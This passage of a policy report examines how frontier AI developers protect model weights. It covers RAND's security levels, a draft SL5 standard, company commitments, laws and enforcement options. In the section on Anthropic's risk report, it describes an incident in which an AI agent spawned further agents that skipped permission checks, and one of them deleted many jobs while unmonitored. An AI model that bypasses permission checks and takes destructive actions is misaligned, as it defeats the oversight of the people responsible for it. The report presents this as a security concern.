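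Each score describes one operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 46%.

The table gives three of RAND's measures for SL3 and three for SL5.

| | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult | Outside production use, they stay on a network with no connection to the outside world |
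| People | Sensitive access needs more than one person's approval | Someone supervises everyone who enters |
| Testing | An elite outside team attacks the company, sometimes posing as a disloyal insider | The company also hunts for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND also reuses several standards from other industries. SL3 includes the 110 controls that defence contractors must follow and, eventually, the extra ones in Level 3 of CMMC. SL4 includes the strictest FedRAMP requirements. In RAND's scheme, a company that has met all of these standards is still far from able to stop a state's best hackers.

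RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, a limit others called unnecessary or unworkable.

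Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop a thief and would get in the way of legitimate work. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying the whole file would take nearly eight months, but the limit would still allow roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second. A large public service produces far more text than this, so it would need a higher limit or many machines with separate limits. With many machines, a thief could take a different part of the file from each one.

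### A draft standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level into something closer to a real standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, which started in March 2025 and has consulted security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project within a non-profit. The people thanked in the standard, who include the heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic's deputy head of security, do not necessarily endorse it.

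The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a web version updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning it keeps the wording of NIST's controls and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose which ones. Under the overlay, developers are to focus on operations that involve the weights or the keys that encrypt them, and one of the two approvers must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

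This format should save work for companies that already use SP 800-53, and assessors who know the catalogue can see what is new. The format also leaves many blanks for companies to fill in. Each developer decides which of its models are dangerous enough for the standard to cover, much as power companies once decided which of their assets were critical.

Under the draft, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that run only code the company has tested and signed. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no outside connections, where researchers and AI models can run experiments. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defence fails.

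### Buildings, chips and staff

This first version covers measures that a developer can't add quickly. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That is feasible only if they start work on these measures years earlier.

The draft's rules for buildings borrow from the American government's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete barrier, and shielding must keep in radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. Staff can't bring in wireless devices. They enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

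Chips take even longer. An AI chip usually sits inside an ordinary computer, and a hacker who controls that computer may be able to read the chip's memory. The draft requires chips that can block such access on their own. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for this protection, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attack. Manufacturers have to add these features before they send a design to the factory, so developers need to ask for them years before they buy the chips.

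Vetting staff is the hardest part to do without a government. The draft sorts employees into five groups by their access to the weights. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the one Americans complete for a security clearance, and the company interviews the references of those with the most access. It repeats the checks every 18 months for the group with the least access and every 13 months for the group with the most. But a private company can use only the records it may lawfully see, and it may have no way to find out, for example, that a foreign intelligence service has been paying an applicant's brother.

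Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. They suggest developers may need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or a new law. The draft gives governments no duties, so this part of SL5 depends on decisions developers can't make.

Nobody knows how to reliably detect training data that an enemy has altered to sabotage a model. It is also unclear whether encrypted links between distant data centres can withstand attacks by the most capable states. The draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

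### Who could use the draft, and who would check

The draft is aimed mainly at a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes an isolated network easier to accept. A company that also sells the model online must keep a copy where customers' requests can reach it, and a thief would probably target that copy. RAND had also concluded that serving customers at SL5 would require new kinds of hardware.

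The draft is weakest on verifying compliance. In the government rules it borrows from, an official outside the project approves each secure room, but the draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site manager. This may be a placeholder, since the draft is only version 0.1, but self-assessment worked badly among defence contractors. A security chief who reports to the chief executive could find it very hard to reject a building that has already cost billions of dollars.

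In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing its own series of overlays for AI systems, most of them for organisations that use AI and one for developers. The paper described what the developer overlay should cover but didn't set out its controls, so nobody could have audited a company against it.

### What the developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared companies' safety policies and found that 11 covered the security of model weights. Only nine had capability thresholds, which are tests of when a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. Weight security is therefore one of the most common promises, but the promises vary widely in precision.

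| Company | Policy | What it promises on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Keeps its ASL-3 protections, which target criminals, activists and corporate spies |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability, and more at "Critical", without using RAND's levels |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Recommends security from about SL2 up to SL4, depending on what the model can do |
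| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Protection against theft for its riskiest models, as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Enough security to stop a "motivated non-state actor" |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with an outside scale, but the company presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do. xAI at least names an attacker, which implies that it does not promise to stop a state. Meta's wording would let the company skip almost any expensive measure. None of the five promises SL5.

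Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic recommends the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and that it cites SL4. Anthropic's own plans for better security are in a separate public list of goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments.

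One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on new kinds of security. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. This is progress, though starting research projects is much easier than preventing espionage.

### Anthropic's change to ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 is the set of protections that Anthropic applies to models above a certain level of danger, such as those that might help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The first such model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025.

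Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, rather than only those a state had compromised. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic still promised to guard against "basic" insider risk, from people without such access.

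"Sophisticated" is misleading here because it describes a person's access, not their skill. A new engineer who can request an hour on the right machine counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department doesn't. The requirement leaves out the people who would find theft easiest.

Anthropic treated the change as a minor revision. ASL-3 was supposed to protect against most attackers, and the company still counted criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees among those it covered. There is a reasonable case for this. Someone who works with the weights every day is very hard to stop, and a terrorist group is less likely than a foreign government to have recruited an engineer with that access. Anthropic could have held back the model until it solved the problem, but a rival without such a policy might then have released a similar one.

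A company that relaxes its own requirement a week before it takes effect gives outsiders little reason to trust the next one. Critics also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many people the definition covered. It was based on access to machines, and while few employees of Anthropic's cloud suppliers have permission to access the weights, many more might be able to reach the machines that process them.

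Unlike ASL-3, RAND's SL3 does include employees who already have access. So a company can fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

### Reviews by outsiders

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the reviews. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND did them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

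That objection deserves some weight. An outside reviewer can interview former staff, read public documents and look for exposed machines, but can't see who approved the last request to copy a file. The review may have missed effective controls, but it may equally have missed weaknesses, as the assessors of DigiNotar and Heartland did even after visiting. A half-level difference on RAND's scale is probably too small for anyone to judge from outside.

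The broader finding does not depend on RAND's access, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine newly discovered flaws, as "out of scope" for its protections. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers and that it was investing heavily to be able to. By RAND's definitions, this puts Anthropic below SL4 and, because its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, not quite at SL3.

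These accounts include no comparable public statement from OpenAI, so there is less evidence about it. It would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is less secure than OpenAI because it disclosed more.

### What Anthropic disclosed

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect weights. Two people have to approve access. Machines run only approved programs, and staff log in with physical security keys. Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth, and employees with special powers over its cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour.

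Several items on this list match RAND's measures for SL3 or above. However, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and removed the caveats from the public version without saying which six controls they concerned. That may be sensible, since publishing a weakness helps thieves. But outside readers can't tell, for example, whether "two people approve access" applies always or only on the newest machines.

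Two incidents in the same document show how people and programs can get around good controls. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, which let them use Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the contractors' route the same day. Nobody reached the weights, but the contractors got in through a supplier, as the thieves at Target had.

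In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm this. An agent that had copied something instead might have left no such clue. The SL5 draft treats misbehaving AI models as a kind of insider threat, but its first version has no measures designed specifically for them.

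Nobody outside Anthropic has formally reviewed the August document. Since April, the company's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, request an external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Trust had not requested one for this document.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, because it is adding computers at several suppliers, some with better security than others, and it thinks attackers are improving faster than defenders. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, believes that the developers could do much more and that governments should require them to. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and provide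 specialist help. Rosen also acknowledges that isolating systems and restricting staff access could slow the companies' research.

### Do secrets like this always leak?

The higher levels are very expensive and may not be worth the money. Some critics, including Muffett, argue that secrets of this kind always leak. Intelligence agencies have lost their hacking tools, and RAND cites breaches at American agencies, Google and Microsoft as proof that heavy spending on security can fail.

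The two leaks of model weights that RAND cites are weak evidence about how easily someone could steal a file that never leaves a guarded building. Meta had sent its model to many researchers before somebody posted it online, and Mistral's model was leaked by an employee of a customer that already had a copy. However, a spy who stole a better-protected model would be unlikely to announce it, and several of RAND's experts said that most elite state operations never become public.

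Even if some leaks are inevitable, their number and timing matter. Suppose a developer builds a new leading model every year for five years, and thieves have a 30% chance of stealing each one while it still leads. The chance of at least one theft is about 83%. If better security cuts the yearly risk to 10%, that chance is still 41%, but the expected number of stolen models falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Delaying a leak also helps, because a model does much less damage if it leaks after everyone has something better.

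The argument is stronger for know-how than for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some valuable research methods fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a departing employee can simply remember them. They identify 44 ways to steal such methods and recommend that few people know the whole of any one method. Weights are harder to steal this way than most secrets, because nobody can memorise several terabytes of numbers.

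### Copying through the front door

A rival may not need to steal a model's weights if distillation gives it most of the benefit. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

But a distilled model is an imitation, and the copier needs a decent model to start from, computers to train it, and a great many answers collected without getting caught. rud.is reports that Anthropic counts an attempt as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the copier's model at coding, hacking or biology.

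Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. On Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites and shortens much of the text the main model writes between actions. Anthropic tested this by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on the original transcripts, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around it.

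As Anthropic argues, stopping distillation makes theft more attractive, because a rival that can no longer learn much from a model's answers has more reason to steal its weights. The same is true of models that a company never sells. For example, Anthropic plans to keep a model it calls Model 2, which it describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, for internal use only. No customer can distill it, so a rival that wants its abilities would have to steal the weights or develop something as good.

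### Rivals that give their weights away

Another objection is that thieves will soon have no need to steal model weights, because other companies publish similar models that anyone can download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of such models is narrowing its gap with the United States. The blogger at rud.is considers one such model, GLM 5.3, as capable as Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5.

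If that is right, protecting Mythos 5's weights does little to keep its abilities from criminals. RAND accepts the principle, since it sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. It recommends protecting only weights that are critical to secure, and a developer could reasonably stop spending money on securing a model once freely available ones are as capable.

That argument supports guarding fewer models, but it is much weaker for the newest ones. A state that steals a model six months ahead of the best freely available one gains six months, or more if the model can speed up the state's own AI research. It would also get a version without safeguards immediately, before anyone outside the company had tested what the model could do. The case for SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how far ahead the leading models are, which is hard for outsiders to judge because of internal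 models such as Model 2.

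## Ways to enforce a model-weight standard

No American or European law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to protect its weights to a particular security level. Several laws cover model security, but they mostly let the developer decide how much protection is enough. The table compares them with a section of the 2025 American defence law (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) and a bipartisan House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

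| Rule | Main wording | Does it set a level? | Outside inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the riskiest models and their physical infrastructure | No | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" | No, disclosure only | No |
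| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | No, disclosure only | No |
| Section 1513 | At the top tier, protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems" | Yes, for defence contractors, once the Department of Defense writes the rules | The department decides |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" | A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

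The European requirement for "adequate" security is loose, because a company can usually find someone who thinks its security is adequate. A voluntary code of practice makes the requirement slightly more specific. Developers that sign must state which attackers their security should stop, and must report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

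Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate the model, but a model's answers reveal very little about who could copy its weights.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the security frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A vague promise is therefore safer for a company than a precise one. A theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would probably not have to report that a spy had copied its weights.

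New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's legislature has also passed a frontier model bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### Federal agreements, orders and bills

Section 1513 comes closest to setting a security level. It covers the weights of any AI system that the Department of Defense (DoD) acquires, and binds the companies that develop, store or host the system under contract. Congress told DoD to build the rules on existing schemes such as CMMC, and Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the rules will go into DoD's contract clauses. But DoD suspended outside CMMC assessments in July 2026, so the new rules may have to rely on a certification scheme that is on hold.

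The law set a mid-June 2026 deadline for a progress update but no deadline for the rules themselves. It also requires DoD to weigh better security against slower AI development. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the new rules with earlier security clauses, which led to fraud settlements with contractors that had accepted the terms without fully complying.

The government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, under voluntary agreements with AI companies. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI take part, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May. CAISI tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the model, so a model could do well even if its weights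 were stored on a badly protected server.

CAISI has no permanent basis in law. In June, a House committee approved a bill to give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created another voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and sets no security level for developers' weights.

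Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The controls came three days after the launch of Fable 5 and followed a disagreement over a possible way around its safeguards, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. The government reportedly finished the scheme's rules in August but had not published them by 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

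Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would replace the main requirements of the state laws with stricter ones. It would make unauthorised access to weights a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says fines could reach $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting or verification rules, and $10 million for disobeying an emergency order to restrict a model.

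The bill has an unusual penalty for lenient verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if it approved a developer whose precautions proved inadequate, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a proper fix. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report problems in writing, which assessors of Microsoft's government cloud reportedly hesitated to do.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to govern the security of frontier developers. Their ratings are judgements based on the case studies and interviews.

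| Option | Who checks | Heaviest sanction | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | Government inspectors and hackers | Fines, suspended operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An assessor the developer chooses, then FedRAMP | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors, then an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
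| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody, unless the developer asks for help | None | Low | Low | Low |

Under the mandatory option, Congress would make CAISI a regulator. Developers would have to meet fixed rules at roughly SL3, and those with the most powerful models would also have to achieve results at SL3 to SL4. Hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA could test their security, and employees could report violations confidentially.

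A developer that failed to meet the standard would first get a deadline for repairs, for example 30 days for a critical fault. If it missed the deadline, fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach the $400 million cap after 78 days. If the missing controls cost $600 million, paying the fine would be cheaper even if the regulator was certain to catch the company. The regulator would therefore have to deter violations mainly through its power to suspend training or release.

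The option sorts developers by training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to which weights need protection from theft. Some models above RAND's lower thresholds are free to download, so nobody needs to steal them. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by covering only nonpublic weights.

Under the second option, the government would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Services that handle ordinary personnel or financial data would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3. Those that handle national security data, such as law enforcement records, would need SL4, and those that handle secret data would need SL5. If OpenAI and Anthropic are still at or just below SL3, neither could sell services that require SL4 or SL5. Agencies would have to go without the best models or waive the rules, as they often did with the rules for secure computers.

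Federal approval may also not cover the systems a thief would target. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies can already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, without those companies applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. An authorisation that covered only the cloud service would not extend to the research cluster.

Industry certification would probably win more willing cooperation, but it carries the same risk of lenient rules as the grid standards. As Mitch and colleagues argue, the industry-run regime for electricity depended on powers the government had authorised. They say the same of payment cards, but the card networks enforce their standard mainly by contract. No equivalent network could shut out an AI developer.

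Developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), its director told Congress that the members share information about threats and vulnerabilities under a voluntary agreement. He wanted clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows competitors to share. He also argued that frontier AI mostly needs established security practices, such as access controls and penetration testing. This is a good argument for starting with SP 800-53, but those practices, even when done well, may not be enough against the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

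The last option, voluntary cooperation, includes some help that developers would need however the standard was enforced. The government could share classified warnings, help vet staff and have its hackers test developers' security. But a company could decline this help if it didn't want to know its weaknesses.

### How sure is the auditor?

How secure a company is and how thoroughly anyone has checked its security are separate questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how thorough the checking is. At AAL-1, the most thorough kind of outside assessment developers now allow, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule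 out serious deception by the company.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. A certificate for model weights would have to give both the SL, which rates the strength of attacker the controls are meant to stop, and the AAL, which rates the depth of the check. "SL3, checked at AAL-1" might mean that an auditor had read the company's account of its controls and found it convincing. If a certificate gave only one number, buyers could mistake a thorough check for protection against strong attackers, as they did with Windows 2000's EAL4 certificate.

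Auditors would need to interview staff and examine training processes, records of decisions and how the company uses its computers. Only a few of them could read the most sensitive documents, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise material that no outsider should see, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

Findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer meets SL3 while its weights are in two data centres. If the developer copies them to a third, run by a different supplier, the finding should lapse until someone checks the new site. This rule would be much stricter than the three-year certificates of CMMC and ISO 27001.

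Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and a job at a developer. They also call for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Random assignment and central payment made pollution auditors in Gujarat much more honest, and a regulator could try the same with a handful of AI auditors.

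### Industry body or government regulator?

The American debate over who should supervise frontier developers can draw on two familiar models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that inspects stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Brokerages fund it, and the law requires most of those that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government agency that approves aircraft designs before airlines can use them and can ground a design that proves unsafe.

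A self-regulatory body for AI, modeled on FINRA, could pay the salaries that security experts command and revise its rules without waiting for Congress. Compulsory membership would stop careless developers from opting out. But FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, expelling one would cost it a fifth of its income.

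An AI regulator modeled on the FAA wouldn't depend on developers for money, but it might depend on them for expertise. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, as it did for Boeing's 737 Max. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the design for 20 months, so a regulator can evidently impose a very costly sanction on a company its country needs. However, the FAA acted only after the second crash, and a theft of weights may leave no obvious evidence to prompt a response.

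Proposals in 2026 fell between the two models. OpenAI suggested writing the state laws into a federal law that would override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies. A *War on the Rocks* article argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic in June shows the need for the kind of body Trump's order avoided creating.

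For model weights, the government has to be involved because it holds the classified information about attackers and the records needed to vet staff, but it need not do every job itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Trump's order for letting the NSA both set the threshold for a powerful model and decide which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, which have secure buildings and expert staff and don't take money from the developers they would assess. The proposal concerns models' abilities, but the same centres would be well suited to checking weight security.

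A regulator with the power to stop a release can also abuse it. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly favour one company over another. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for an emergency order, let the developer challenge it in court, and make it expire after 45 or 90 days.

### Who could withhold something developers need?

Cloud companies have some of the power over AI developers that card networks have over shops. They own many of the machines that hold the weights, and they could make good security a condition of service.

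Cloud companies also have strong reasons not to cut off AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn a lot from selling computing power to developers and have invested in some of them. Google also competes with other developers. A cloud company that cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would hurt its own sales and thousands of businesses that use the models, just as Visa would have hurt merchants by cutting off Heartland. The largest technology companies have their own data centres, so no outside supplier could cut them off.

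Chipmakers have even less power once they have delivered the chips. Nvidia could refuse to sell more to a careless developer, but it would lose revenue, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Chipmakers can help more by building in the protections that the SL5 draft calls for. A government could also attach security conditions to export licences for chips that developers use abroad.

Insurers may help enforce a standard because they pay when things go wrong. The insurer owned by American nuclear companies, for example, considers plants' grades when it sets premiums. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the government to carry explicit cover. Insurance would suit ransomware and other losses that produce a claim better than it would suit the theft of weights by a foreign state. An insurer loses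 nothing if nobody notices the theft, and even if it comes to light, most of the harm may fall on strangers who can't trace it to the developer.

Government buyers can already use Section 1513, but a developer with enough private customers can refuse their terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld. A developer willing to accept that designation over a principle might also give up defence work to avoid the cost of SL5.

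### A failed test in release week

Suppose an assessor has certified a developer at SL3. Three days before the developer plans to release its newest model, ten hired hackers report that, after two months of trying, they reached the cluster that holds the model and copied out a dummy file as large as the weights.

| Regime | Who outside the company learns of it? | Who can act by Thursday? |
|---|---|---|
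| Laws now in force | Nobody has to, since no real weights were taken | The European Commission in theory, if it finds out |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier, if the developer is large enough to need one | The commerce secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Mandatory federal standards | The regulator, if it ordered the test | The regulator |
| Authorisation for federal use | FedRAMP, through the company's list of faults | FedRAMP, but only over government use |
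| Industry certification | The industry's committee, if its rules require a report | The committee can suspend the certificate |
| Voluntary cooperation | A government agency, if it ran the test | Nobody |

Under most of these regimes, the company could release the model on Thursday with a known route to its weights still open. Even under RAND's mandatory option, the company might normally first get 30 days to repair a critical fault, and a state hacking agency could do a lot in that time.

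The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would be hard to use to enforce a model-weight standard. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers risks from how a developer stores a model, so the secretary could argue that thieves might use the model to make a weapon, but a failed test alone would be thin evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly argues that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

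The Commerce Department used export controls within days of a launch in June. Export controls are fast enough for this case, but the government has published no weight-security standard to go with them, so a developer could not know in advance what would trigger them.

One failed test also doesn't prove that the certificate was wrong. Suppose the assessor was 80% sure that the company met SL3, and that a team like this succeeds against 10% of companies that do and 60% of those that don't. After the break-in, the chance that the company meets SL3 is

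(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%

If a second, equally independent team also succeeded, it would fall to 10%. That is a good reason to order a second test quickly and wait for the result before permanently withdrawing the certificate.

Blocking the release may be the wrong sanction. It would cost the developer a lot of money and annoy its customers, but leave the weights in the cluster that the hackers had reached. Release does make theft somewhat easier, because the company has to copy the weights to more machines. A regulator could instead order the company to disconnect the research cluster, cut the number of people with access and keep the model in one well-guarded data centre until it passes another test. Customers might get slower service for a few weeks. This sanction would be mild enough to use, like the browser makers' decision to reject only Entrust's new certificates.

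It would work only if the regulator learned of the failure on Monday, so the testers should have to report to the regulator and the company at the same time, whoever pays them. The regulator could keep a harsher measure, such as suspending the model's use, for a company that failed again or refused to cooperate.

### Where AI differs from the older industries

Frontier developers are much easier to check because there are very few of them. The American health department at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. The same number spread across six developers would give each one ten inspectors, enough to visit often and learn how the company works. But each developer is also harder to punish when there are so few, because agencies and businesses come to depend on it.

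Foreign states are among the likely thieves of model weights. Owners of American nuclear plants don't have to defend their plants against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. If a developer has to reach SL4 or SL5, someone must decide how to divide that job between the company and the government. Otherwise, the company may be blamed for failing to stop an attack that only a government could have detected.

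Nobody can recall stolen weights, and regulators can't rely on breach reports to find careless companies, because companies can't report thefts they don't detect. Regulators would have to get much of their evidence of weak security from mock attacks like those on nuclear plants. These tests would have to be frequent, because AI companies change their systems far more often than power plants do.

Assessors would become targets too. An assessor that worked for every developer would hold a list of each one's weaknesses, and a spy might find it easier to steal from the assessor than from the developers. Assessors would need security close to that of the companies they examine, and the most sensitive findings should probably never leave the developer's building. These requirements would be a serious obstacle for anyone hoping to build a large market of assessors quickly, as DoD did with CMMC.

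### Cost, secrecy and competition with China

Mitch and colleagues expect mandatory standards to cost the industry more than the other options, and smaller developers may struggle most. Companies have also objected to audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The Act partly addresses these concerns by limiting its heaviest duties to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company of that size can afford an audit but may not be able to afford SL5 buildings.

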